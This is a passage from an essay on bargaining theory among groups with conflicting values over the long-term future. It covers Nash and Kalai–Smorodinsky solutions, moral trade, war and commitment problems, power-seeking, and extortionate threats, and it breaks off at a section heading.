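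Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the individually rational outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For the ecologists and welfarists, that means maximising

(W − 20)(E − 80) = (W − 20)(20 − W²/100).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 20 + 0.4W − 0.03W² = 0, or 3W² − 40W − 2000 = 0. The positive root is W = (40 + 160)/6 ≈ 33.3, so E = 100 − 11.1 ≈ 88.9. Tomasik searched in steps of two points and found an answer of around (34, 88).

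The welfarists have gained 13.3 points and the ecologists 8.9. Here, one more point for the welfarists would take about two thirds of a point from the ecologists, and 8.9 is also about two thirds of 13.3. So a small shift that raised one side's gain by 1% would lower the other's by about 1%. Anywhere else on the stretch, some shift would raise one side's gain by a larger percentage than it lowered the other's, increasing the product of the two gains.

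This also helps show why Nash's conditions lead to the product. Scale invariance lets us choose new units in which the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each side's gain at (33.3, 88.9) counts as 1. The curve then has a slope of −1 at (1, 1), and because the feasible set is convex, all of it lies on or below the line where the two gains add up to 2. If the parties could reach every point on or below that line, the problem would be symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry together would require (1, 1). That point is still available when we remove the options that don't really exist, so by contraction independence it is still the solution.

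If the two sides had even odds in the race, the disagreement point would be (50, 50). Maximising the product (W − 50)(50 − W²/100) then gives 3W² − 100W − 5000 = 0, so W ≈ 60.8 and E ≈ 63.1. The two numbers differ despite the equal odds because the curve isn't symmetric. At W = 50 the ecologists can have 75, but at E = 50 the welfarists can have only 70.7.

### Giving up one of the conditions

Contraction independence is the most disputed condition. Suppose a treaty rules out any deal worth more than 89 to the ecologists, whose best possible deal was previously worth 96. Nash's rule still gives them 88.9, because that deal remains possible, though one might expect the lower maximum to leave them slightly worse off.

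Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to a unique solution. They replaced contraction independence with the requirement that a party should never lose when the feasible set grows but the most the other party could get stays the same. Nash's rule breaks this requirement. Suppose two parties start from nothing, each could get at most 100, and the best balanced deal gives them 75 each. Then a new deal becomes available, worth 100 to the first party and 70 to the second. It raises the product of their gains from 5,625 to 7,000, so Nash's rule selects it, and the second party loses 5 even though the options only expanded. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both parties about 77 by mixing the new deal with the second party's favourite.

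Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. With the odds at 80 to 20, the welfarists could gain at most 44.7 − 20 = 24.7, and the ecologists at most 96 − 80 = 16. So we need the point on the curve where

(W − 20)/24.7 = (E − 80)/16.

Substituting for E and solving the quadratic gives W ≈ 33.5 and E ≈ 88.8, which is almost the same as Nash's answer and gives each side about 55% of its largest possible gain. With the treaty in force, the two rules give different outcomes, because the ecologists' largest possible gain is now 9 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves to about (37.1, 86.2).

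A simpler method is to choose the deal with the largest equally weighted sum of W and E. The total is W + 100 − W²/100, which peaks where 1 − W/50 = 0, so W = 50 and E = 75. The ecologists would refuse this deal because they expect 80 from the race. The calculation doesn't use the disagreement point, so it gives the same answer whatever the odds are. Among deals that both sides would accept, the largest total is at (44.7, 80), where the welfarists get the entire gain.

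The sum also gives up scale invariance. If we score the welfarists from 0 to 200, we maximise 2W + E on the old scale, and the peak moves to W = 100, E = 0. Merely relabelling the scale has handed the welfarists the whole future. To use the sum, somebody has to decide how many points of ecologist satisfaction are worth one point of welfarist satisfaction, and an antirealist who thinks nothing makes one exchange rate correct will find that awkward. Nash's rule avoids the decision, because doubling one side's gain doubles the product everywhere and leaves its peak where it was. (Whether Nash's solution still carries moral weights of its own is a further question.)

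The same difficulty affects what Kıbrıs calls the egalitarian rule, which gives both parties equal gains and also needs a common unit. Here it would give the welfarists less than Nash's rule does.

| Rule | W and E at 20–80 odds | W and E at even odds | Nash's condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33.3 and 88.9 | 60.8 and 63.1 | none |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 33.5 and 88.8 | 60.8 and 63.0 | contraction independence |
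| Equal gains | 30.6 and 90.6 | 61.8 and 61.8 | scale invariance |
| Equal-weight sum | 50 and 75 | 50 and 75 | scale invariance |

When there are more than two factions, some of them might break away and make their own deal. Tomasik mentions three proposals for extending bargaining theory to such cases. They can divide the same gains differently, and he doesn't expect the mathematics alone to determine which one people would use.

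### How power enters

The word "symmetry" makes Nash's solution sound fairer than it is. The condition's effect is easier to see if we replace the curve with a simpler feasible set, in which W and E can add up to at most 120 and neither can exceed 100. This set is symmetric. At even odds, the disagreement point (50, 50) is symmetric too, and the two sides get 60 each. At odds of 80 to 20 in the ecologists' favor, fighting produces a total of 100, so a deal creates 20 extra points, which Nash's rule splits equally. The welfarists end up with 30 and the ecologists with 90, which preserves the 60-point lead the ecologists had before the bargain.

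This division doesn't violate the symmetry condition, which applies only when the disagreement point is also symmetric. The condition rules out favouring the ecologists merely for being ecologists. If the welfarists had been the stronger side, they would have got the 90. Ruth might reasonably call this impartial, but that would do little to reassure her if she were the weaker party.

The solution also doesn't depend on how the ecologists came to have an 80% chance. They might have won support by honest argument or by seizing a rival's laboratories. In all the rules that Kıbrıs reviews, two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point have the same solution, however else they differ. Some critics object to this, and anyone who thinks that fairness depends partly on history should probably object too.

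Nash meant his rule to describe what rational bargainers would do, though others have since used it to advise arbitrators. Later work gives the descriptive reading some support. Suppose two people take turns proposing how to divide something, and each rejected offer delays agreement. Kıbrıs reports that as the players become more patient, the outcome of this game approaches the Nash solution. Selfish bargaining can therefore produce the same division as the four conditions, so it is hard to treat the Nash solution as evidence that the parties were trying to be fair.

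The parties can also change the disagreement point. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor describes it as the result of the fallback strategies the two players choose in case talks fail, so each has a motive to choose one that hurts the other. Suppose the ecologists commit to racing so destructively that, without a deal, the welfarists would expect 10 instead of 20 and the ecologists 78 instead of 80. Nash's solution moves from (33.3, 88.9) to about (30.6, 90.6). The ecologists gain without carrying out the threat, which would have hurt them too. Diffractor suggests using "kinder" fallback points to make bargains depend less on threats, but regards the problem as open.

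A party's attitude to risk also affects its share. Kıbrıs imagines a country that wants to join the European Union and is negotiating the tariff it will charge on European goods, anywhere from 0 to 1. If both sides are neutral about risk, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more cautious, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, Nash's rule sets it at 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at about 0.38. Both rules give less to a party that would be nearly as pleased with a modest share as with a large one. People therefore have a reason to seem less cautious than they are, and it isn't obvious why a fair procedure should reward them for it.

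Timing can matter for a similar reason. Many people today have some wants that a small amount of wealth would satisfy and others that would keep growing. Forethought's essay on convergence points out that such people might get most of what they want if Nash bargaining took place now. Once they were very rich, they would have only the open-ended wants left to bargain over, and those are much harder to satisfy. But a weak party that expects to grow may prefer to wait. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is in this position and compares it to a start-up deciding when to sell. Waiting can backfire, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and by 2012 was worth less than that on the stock market.

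Agents can gain leverage from having something to offer as well as from power. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, with the first twice as likely to win a contest for all the matter. With nothing to trade, they would split the matter two to one. Now suppose someone invents a staple with room for paperclips inside, so that matter made into staples also yields half as many paperclips as it would if used only for paperclips. The staple-maker has no use for this feature but can offer it in return for more matter. If the staple-maker gets a share s of the matter, the paperclip-maker's satisfaction is 1 − s/2, and Nash's rule maximises (s − 1/3)(1/3 − s/2). This gives s = 1/2, which raises the staple-maker's share from a third to a half and the paperclip-maker's satisfaction from two thirds to three quarters.

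### What could make the terms fair

Suppose Ruth wants terms that don't depend on who would win. She could have both sides bargain as if they began with an equal claim on the future. If an equal claim means an even chance of getting everything, the disagreement point is (50, 50) and the outcome is (60.8, 63.1). The welfarists do far better than the 33.3 they would get by bargaining from their real odds, and the ecologists do far worse than the 88.9 they would get that way. The ecologists also do worse than the 80 they could expect from the race, so they would need a reason to sign other than advancing their own values.

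She could also look for a disagreement point that is neutral in some other way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, needed one because their bargainers are moral theories in the mind of one undecided person, and there is no fact about what would happen if talks between theories broke down. They suggest several candidates. The "anti-utopia" point gives each party the lowest score it could get from any available option. For the ecologists and welfarists that is (0, 0), and maximising W × E gives W ≈ 57.7 and E ≈ 66.7. The "random dictator" point gives each party its favourite outcome with a probability equal to its weight. With equal weights this is (50, 50) again, and with weights of 20% and 80% it is the same as the disagreement point given by the race.

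Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention "doing nothing" as a possible default. This default favors the ecologists, who want to keep wild nature as it is. If doing nothing leaves every ecosystem in place, the disagreement point is (0, 100), no deal can improve on it for the ecologists, and the welfarists get nothing. Each of these defaults treats the two sides even-handedly in some sense, yet the welfarists' share ranges from 0 to 60.8. So choosing a neutral starting point is a substantive decision, and Ruth and Owen could disagree about it as much as they do about suffering.

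They would also have to decide who counts as a party. Suppose that, starting from (0, 0), the ecologists split into two factions with identical aims. If each faction has equal standing, we maximise W × E × E, and the outcome shifts from (57.7, 66.7) to (44.7, 80), so the ecologists gain 13 points just by splitting. One remedy is the weighted Nash solution, which raises each party's gain to a power that represents its weight. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, dividing a party into identical copies then makes no difference, provided that the copies share its original weight.

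The weights could be based on the number of supporters, which would express the equal standing of persons, or on power, which would bring back the inequality that a neutral starting point had removed. In this example, starting from (0, 0) with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 happens to give exactly the same outcome, (33.3, 88.9), as an unweighted bargain that starts from the race. If the parties used both the unequal weights and the unequal starting point, they would count the ecologists' strength twice, and the welfarists would get only about 26.2.

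A fair bargain could use the same formula as a power-weighted compromise. The two would differ in where the parties start and how much weight each party has, which Nash's conditions don't specify.

### Bargains and ballots

Voting seems to avoid these difficulties, since everyone has one vote and nobody needs to estimate who would win a fight, but it can leave a minority with nothing even when a compromise would take little from the majority. Suppose the ecologists make up 80% of the electorate and vote through their favourite outcome, W = 0, E = 100. Compared with the Nash outcome of (33.3, 88.9), the ecologists gain 11 points and the welfarists lose 33. Because the curve is very flat at this end, the ecologists could have given the welfarists their first ten points by giving up one of their own, but a majority voting for its favourite outcome has no reason to do so.

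The same thing would happen if the ecologists had 51% of the votes. In a bargain, the welfarists' share would rise from about a third to around 60% as their chance of winning the race rose from 20% to nearly 50%. Under majority rule, their share would stay at 0% until they passed 50%, then jump to 100%.

Forethought's *Better Futures* gives a present-day example. Most rich countries make it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Most people don't value these drugs highly, but a minority does, and the drugs are arguably not very harmful to society. In a distant future, a majority could likewise forbid an activity or way of life that matters little to them but is almost all that matters to some other people. People who think the drugs do serious harm will reject the example, but they can still accept the general point.

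Voters can reduce the problem when they have several issues to decide. The welfarists could support the ecologists on some other law in return for a ban on the cruellest practices, but then they are bargaining with votes. Majority rule does help weak parties in one way, by giving a person without money or weapons the same vote as anyone else. Bargaining instead protects minorities by letting them refuse a deal. That protection is only as strong as their disagreement point, so a minority that would be crushed without a deal can't expect much from its veto.

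### What people call the best compromise

Philosophers who argue about these formulas usually rely on their own intuitions about a few cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested a much larger set of cases on members of the public. They asked people to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, less travel, cheaper visits or longer lives. Participants chose the proposal they thought was the "best compromise".

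In one scenario, the first of three proposals would save three groups 51, 1 and 1 dollars per medical visit. The second would save them 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and the third would save each group 51 dollars. The second has the largest sum, 203 compared with 153 for the third. The third has the largest product, 132,651 compared with 10,201 for the second, because one very low number makes the whole product small. Moore and colleagues call the sum "utilitarian" and the product "contractualist", because the product is Nash's formula, a standard model of agreement.

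For the main test, they built scenarios from the numbers 1, 51 and 101, and sampled 18 in which the two formulas favoured different proposals. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart in which the area of the bars matched the sum, a chart in which the volume of a box matched the product, or both. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to the scenarios where the formulas disagreed. Participants guessing at random would have chosen any given proposal about 33% of the time.

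| What participants saw | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

People favored the product over the sum by a wide margin in every condition, even those whose chart was designed to make the sum easy to see. A second set of scenarios, with numbers drawn at random from 1 to 101, showed the same trend. Moore and colleagues also put the questions to language models. GPT-4, the most capable they tested, never chose the sum's proposal when the formulas disagreed. When the formulas agreed, it did no better than chance in three of the four conditions.

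The human results are clear evidence against the plain sum, but weaker evidence for the product. People who saw only numbers chose the proposal favoured by both formulas just 42% of the time, so many of them may have found the task confusing or used some other method. Moore and colleagues also tested a formula that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality, using penalties of various sizes. Participants preferred the product wherever the two formulas gave different results. But with two of the moderate penalties, the formula gave the same result as the product in every scenario they analysed. The experiment doesn't show whether people were doing something like multiplying or simply disliked seeing a group left with almost nothing.

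The sample was also unusual, since the participants were experienced online workers living in the United States who had passed a test on reading charts, which only 646 of 3,239 people did. The scenarios, too, were chosen because the two formulas disagreed on them. The formulas disagreed in only 0.8% of all possible scenarios using 1, 51 and 101, and in about 17% of scenarios using the random numbers.

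The experiment differs most from Ruth and Owen's situation in its treatment of power. The participants divided benefits among strangers and had nothing of their own at stake. The three groups were the same size, started from the same baseline, and could not have taken more by refusing to agree. The benefits came in comparable units, such as dollars and years, so nobody had to weigh an ecologist's satisfaction against a welfarist's. The answers suggest that many people, when they judge from outside and the parties start level, would give up some of the total to avoid leaving anyone with next to nothing. The experiment didn't test whether the same people would accept (33.3, 88.9) as a fair compromise between a weak side and a strong one, or whether the strong side would accept anything less.

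## Bargaining as a way to advance one's own values

Ruth doesn't have to care about fairness to want a deal with Owen. She could reason from four premises:

1. Owen and others will go on holding values different from hers.
2. Contesting control of the future would be risky or costly.
3. Some settlement would give each side at least what it could expect from the contest.
4. Both sides would keep to that settlement.

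If these are all true, Ruth can expect a bargain to serve her values at least as well as a fight would. She needn't think Owen's values have any claim on her. Tomasik has serious reservations about colonising space, but would let others pursue it in the hope that they would accept safeguards against future suffering. He thinks compromise matters even when you don't care at all what the other factions want. A realist could use the same argument, but it suits an antirealist especially well because it relies only on what people want and what they could win.

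Ruth already has fairly good reason to expect disagreement to last, since ethics has so many free parameters. The other premises depend more on circumstances.

### What a fight would waste

Tomasik points out that two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows could instead take 50 each and avoid injury. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders don't do the same, when both sides could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing beforehand.

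Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the $100, so fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the first side would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the first side a fraction *a* of the prize's value and the second a fraction *b*. Both sides then prefer to war any settlement that gives the first side a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

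Fearon's claim that an acceptable settlement exists rests on three assumptions: each side has some true probability of winning, neither side prefers an even gamble on the whole prize to half of it, and the prize is divisible. These assumptions are modest, so the claim is stronger than it may look.

The range of settlements that both sides would accept can be very narrow, though, because it depends on the losses from war relative to the value of winning. A war that ruined half the cities on Earth would be a catastrophe by ordinary standards, but someone who wanted billions of star systems might count the loss as 1% of the prize. If Ruth and Owen would each lose the equivalent of 1% of the stars in a war, and the odds are even, the only splits that both would accept lie between 49–51 and 51–49. Slight overconfidence would rule out even those. If Ruth put her chance of winning at 52% and Owen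 put his at 51%, she would want at least 51% of the stars and he would want at least 50%.

Fearon argues that rational people with the same information shouldn't disagree about the odds, but opponents rarely have the same information and often have reasons to hide what they know. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50%. The Japanese had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much their own army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had simply said so, and explaining their plan would have made winning harder. Factions racing to build an AI that would control the future would probably be at least as secretive.

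The costs can also be lopsided. If a war might leave the galaxy empty forever, Owen risks losing everything he hoped for there, while Ruth, who values each inhabited system at −102, risks losing nothing she hoped for. She could hold out for better terms simply because she minds that disaster less.

Star systems are at least easy to divide. Even when a prize seems indivisible, rivals can take turns or draw lots. France and Prussia could in principle have done so for the Spanish throne instead of going to war over it in 1870, and Fearon reports that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes should be seen as commitment problems rather than as a separate explanation for war. Rivals could toss a coin for a throne if they trusted the loser to accept the result.

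### What people with different values can trade

People with different values can often gain much more by trading than they would save by avoiding a fight, because each can give up things that matter more to the other. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how farms treat animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty as long as he stops eating meat, and both think the world is better for it. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ.

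People who are opposed on an issue can still trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. If the two gifts would cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can benefit both even if they disagree about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then sees the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own cause, so both still gain from the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own charity.

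Ord doesn't think it matters for moral trade whether moral disagreements are more like differences of belief or of desire, since people trade profitably because of both. Ruth could therefore bargain with a convinced realist without either of them having to win the argument about metaethics first.

A very advanced civilisation would still have many opportunities of this kind. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that some groups might want rocky planets to live on, or care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, while others didn't mind where their resources were. Some might be impatient and others willing to wait. If nobody knew whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy, people who disliked risk could sell their claims on it to people who didn't. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a few were total utilitarians,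 the majority could keep the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians, which would give both groups nearly the best future they could imagine.

People who dislike risk can also gain from bargaining. Tomasik mentions an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for more. She should trade a tiny chance of ruling the universe for a near-certainty of that one copy. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill uses similar reasoning to argue that the United States should commit itself to sharing power and benefits after developing superintelligence, since 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. That argument is convincing for a country whose citizens mainly want long and comfortable lives. But Ruth and Owen would rate the two options equally, because their values are linear in stars.

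They might gain more from goods that serve both sets of values. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might together create beings both very blissful and very wise. Suppose engineers could redesign the minds in each star system to produce 90 units of happiness and half a unit of suffering, instead of 98 and 2. Owen would value a system at 89.5, down from 96. Ruth would value it at 90 − 50 = 40, up from −102. A contest with even odds between Owen's original plan and an empty galaxy has an expected value per system of 48 for Owen and −51 for Ruth, so the redesign is far better for both.

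Owen would turn the redesign down only if he thought his chance of winning was above 93%, and then Ruth could offer him something extra. Tomasik thinks that people who want to reduce suffering could give others stars and planets that they might otherwise have controlled, in exchange for running slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer. Money might be the wrong thing to offer, because people seem to become less willing to compromise when they are offered money to give up something they hold sacred. They are more open to exchanging one sacred thing for another.

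### Values that leave little to trade

The redesign might not be possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect only small gains between people with linear values who don't discount the future, because the most efficient way to produce what each wants will probably be very specific. Having similar values can make the gains even smaller. Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods and agree that nobody can worship both at once. Either could probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. The two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best are in the same position as Annie and Bob.

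The limiting case is the version of Tomasik's example in which the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker have no combined product to make. The paperclip-maker is twice as likely to win a fight, and it is indifferent between a guaranteed two thirds of the matter and a two-thirds chance of all of it. The staple-maker is likewise indifferent between a guaranteed third and a one-third chance of all of it. They can therefore gain from bargaining only by avoiding the damage of a fight.

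Some agents would rather gamble than split the resources evenly. Tomasik imagines one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If it has an even chance of getting all the matter in the reachable universe, M, its expected value is M²/2. A guaranteed half of the matter would give it only (M/2)² = M²/4. It would give up the gamble only for at least about 71% of the matter, since 0.71² is roughly a half, and two such agents can't both get that much.

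An agent with increasing returns could still make a deal with a cautious opponent. Suppose the opponent's satisfaction is the square root of its share. It would then value a guaranteed quarter as much as an even chance of everything, so any split that gives the first agent between 71% and 75% is better for both than an even gamble. Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare. If two of them met, they could toss a coin instead of fighting. Ord recommends lotteries for some one-off cases in which no single option suits both parties.

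### Whether the deal would hold

Whoever loses a coin toss for the galaxy has a strong motive to demand another, so the parties need some way to enforce their agreement. Ord distinguishes factual trust from counterfactual trust. Victoria needs factual trust that Paul has stopped eating meat. She could check on him, or each could put money in escrow and lose it if they cheated. She also needs counterfactual trust that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, and no contract can settle that, because Paul himself may not know.

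Ord notes that if nobody can enforce a deal and no reputation is at stake, most forms of consequentialism imply that people should break it as soon as doing so does more good. As someone who cares only about outcomes, Ruth may therefore be a less attractive partner than someone who thinks that lying and breaking promises are simply wrong.

Even with perfect information, two sides can fail to keep a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose Ruth and Owen would each lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize in a war, and whoever strikes first wins 60% of the time. Each then needs at least 60 − 5 = 55% of the prize to have no reason to attack first, so no split can satisfy both. An equal split is better for both than a war, but neither could trust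 the other to respect it.

Changes in power cause similar trouble. Suppose Ruth's side has even odds of winning a war today but will have only a 20% chance in ten years. Owen can promise not to ask for more when he is stronger, but he will have little reason to keep the promise. Ruth may decide to fight now, more from fear of the peace terms she would have to accept later than from fear of an attack. Concessions can also shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. A war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. Star systems could be just as useful in a future conflict.

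People who deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to behave well. Tomasik thinks they should cooperate first and withdraw help only from those who don't reciprocate, but he regards the race to control the first general AI as a one-time contest. MacAskill is more hopeful about agreements to slow AI down, because rivals would probably find out if one of them sped up and could respond in kind along the way.

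Tomasik suggests settling the terms before anyone launches the first probes. Each faction could take a different region, or every probe could carry the same agreed mixture of projects, which would remove the incentive to colonise more than one's share. If star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, factions might keep to a division without outside enforcement once everyone had arrived. An agreement would be harder to enforce if a single faction won the AI race outright, because nobody would be left to hold it to its promises.

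Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns about giving AI agents the power to bind themselves. Such commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene, and rivals might race to make incompatible ones. Ruth should probably be more confident that an acceptable deal exists than that it would last.

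### Settling early

Ruth could also give up much less by making a deal early, while many people still have wants that a little wealth would satisfy. Suppose a neighbour, Nell, gets satisfaction of 10√x + y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is the resources she controls in distant galaxies. If she has four units to live on, a fifth unit would add 10(√5 − √4), or about 2.4, so she would give up as many as 2.4 units of galactic resources for it. Once she has 25 units to live on, she would give up less than one unit of galactic resources for another.

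Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine this bargaining happening before space is widely settled, so the parties would trade claims on resources that nobody had reached. If everyone waits until they are rich, Ruth will face many more rivals for those resources, some with selfish wants, such as owning galaxies as collector's items. But by then, people whose wants are easily met would have dropped out of the competition. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess, very roughly, that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in a thousand of those with close to linear preferences.

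Nell would willingly sell her share of the galaxy for the price of a doctor's visit, but few people would call it fair to buy it from a poor woman so cheaply. She might also regret the sale. MacAskill favours explicitly temporary agreements for decisions that nobody yet knows how to make well. His example is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Temporary terms would protect Nell from a permanent mistake, but when they expired she would have to bargain with whoever had become powerful in the meantime.

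### Seeking power instead

Ruth could accept everything so far and still decide to seek as much power as possible. If only a narrow range of futures would be much good by her standards, and other people won't adopt her values, then most of what others control will be wasted, as she sees it. On this view, she should spend her inheritance on the movement that hopes to take over.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply with a calculation. Suppose first that there is almost no convergence between beings with different preferences. You have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to be a hundred-millionth as valuable as it would be if you had all of it. The second figure is higher because you might influence a major decision or make some good trades. If you devoted your life to gaining power and increased your share a hundredfold, the future would be worth a millionth of that maximum,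 a gain of about one millionth.

Now suppose that a good fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would converge on the same values in good conditions and be motivated to promote them. The future then has much better prospects. If civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and will achieve 10% of its potential value if it does, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.001% would add 0.00001 × 10%, which is also one millionth of the potential value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that someone who devoted their life to the problem could add more than that, and therefore recommend acting much more on the assumption that convergence is possible.

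They concede that if they were certain there would be no convergence, they would have an argument for seeking power, though there may be other arguments against it. They also accept that the calculation fails for anyone already extremely powerful. Someone with 1% of the world's power who could double it might add a full percentage point, ten thousand times as much as the person in the example.

Whether a firm antirealist should work on humanity's prospects or seek power for herself depends on how likely she thinks it is that convergence is possible. Suppose Ruth could add ten millionths of all the value at stake by improving humanity's prospects if convergence is possible, and one millionth by seeking power if it isn't. She should work on humanity's prospects if she thinks the chance that convergence is possible is above one in eleven. If she thinks it is one in a thousand, she should do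 so only if her work could add about a thousandth of all the value at stake, which hardly anyone's could. Antirealism doesn't imply either probability, but Ruth's estimate should probably be low, because convergence would help her only if it were on values she could accept.

She has another reason to hesitate, which doesn't depend on convergence. Power is relative, and Owen can follow the same advice. If both increase their spending on the contest a hundredfold, their odds stay the same and they waste the extra money, much as Rebecca and Christopher would have. An agreement to limit the contest could be one of the best trades open to them.

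Power still matters in bargaining. When the animal welfarists' chance of winning rose from 20% to 50%, their satisfaction under Nash's solution rose from 33.3 to 60.8, an average of about 0.9 points for each extra percentage point. A purely self-interested Ruth would therefore build up her power for as long as doing so was worth it, and then bargain from that stronger position.

### Threats

A party can also get better terms if it is able to make things worse. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice credibly commits to mistreating a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he thinks are worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Bargaining encourages such threats because Alice has no reason to mistreat the animals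 unless somebody might give her resources not to.

Threats are most dangerous for people who think bad things weigh much more heavily than good ones. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and 99% on good things. Someone who gives goods and bads equal weight would value this future at 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 100 if nobody had carried out any threats. Someone who, like Ruth, gives bads 100 times as much weight as goods would value it at 99 − 100 = −1. Views on which goods count only up to some limit, while bads count separately and without limit, are also very vulnerable, because extra good things can't make up for the harm. People with moral scruples could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat, since they might give resources to people who threaten them and never extort anything in return.

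It can be hard to distinguish a threat from an ordinary offer. Suppose Owen asks Ruth to pay him for using the gentler design in his star systems. This is a trade if he would otherwise have used the original design, but extortion if he drew up the original only so that she would pay him to abandon it. To tell which, Ruth would need to know what he would have done if she hadn't been there, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again.

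Ord worries about a mild version of this, in which someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat starts eating it in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse. This argument is less reassuring about threats, because an extortioner can start a negotiation whether or not the victim wants one.

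Ruth might resolve never to give in to threats. If everybody believed her, nobody would have a reason to threaten her. But someone might misjudge her or might already have made a binding commitment, and then the suffering would take place. Legal systems already forbid many kinds of extortion and blackmail, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that value-destroying threats would be very hard to define objectively, and they aren't sure that a law against all of them would be stable or acceptable to everyone. There is little public research on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill haven't studied it in depth, but they think we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

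Threats also weaken the case for bargaining by lowering what Ruth could expect without a settlement, which is the baseline her argument uses to judge one. She might accept terms much better than the disaster Owen has arranged and still be worse off than if neither of them had been able to bargain.

### When self-interest leads to equal terms

Even without threats, a settlement that Ruth reaches in this way will be a compromise weighted by power. We may sometimes be glad of that, as in Tomasik's example of Farmer Joe, who thinks that African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. A compromise with Joe would be more than 99% against slavery, because his opponents are so much stronger, and they might give him a couple of extra shirts in return for letting them try to persuade him. But wherever slaveholders had the power, a compromise of this kind would have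 favoured them.

Self-interest can lead to equal terms if the parties are about equally strong. With even odds, the ecologists and welfarists reach the same outcome whether they bargain from their actual chances or from an equal claim on the future. The agreement is fair by the standard of equal claims, but only while the odds stay even. If Owen's chance rises to 80%, he no longer has a self-interested reason to offer the old terms.

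Uncertainty about who will be stronger can also give both sides a reason to bargain as equals, even if neither cares about fairness. Suppose the ecologists and welfarists know that one side will soon have an 80% chance of winning, but each is equally likely to be that side. If they wait and then use Nash's solution, the welfarists will get 84.8 if they are the stronger side and 33.3 if they are the weaker one, for an average of about 59. The ecologists will get 88.9 or 28.1, for an average of 58.5. If they agree now as equals, the welfarists get 60.8 and the ecologists 63.1, which is better than either side can expect from waiting.

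Something similar might be true of values. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that none of us knows what we would want after long reflection, so people might now accept a widely endorsed procedure that they would reject after reflecting. This gives only people who are uncertain a reason to agree. Someone who knows that their side will be strong has no such reason, and nobody has a self-interested reason to protect those who will never have any power.

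An agreement made before the parties know who is stronger still faces the problem of enforcing promises, because whoever turns out to be stronger will want to renegotiate. If Ruth learns that she has an 80% chance of winning, and nobody can hold her to equal terms, she will keep offering them only if she values fairness for its own sake.

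## Fairness as a commitment rather than a tactic

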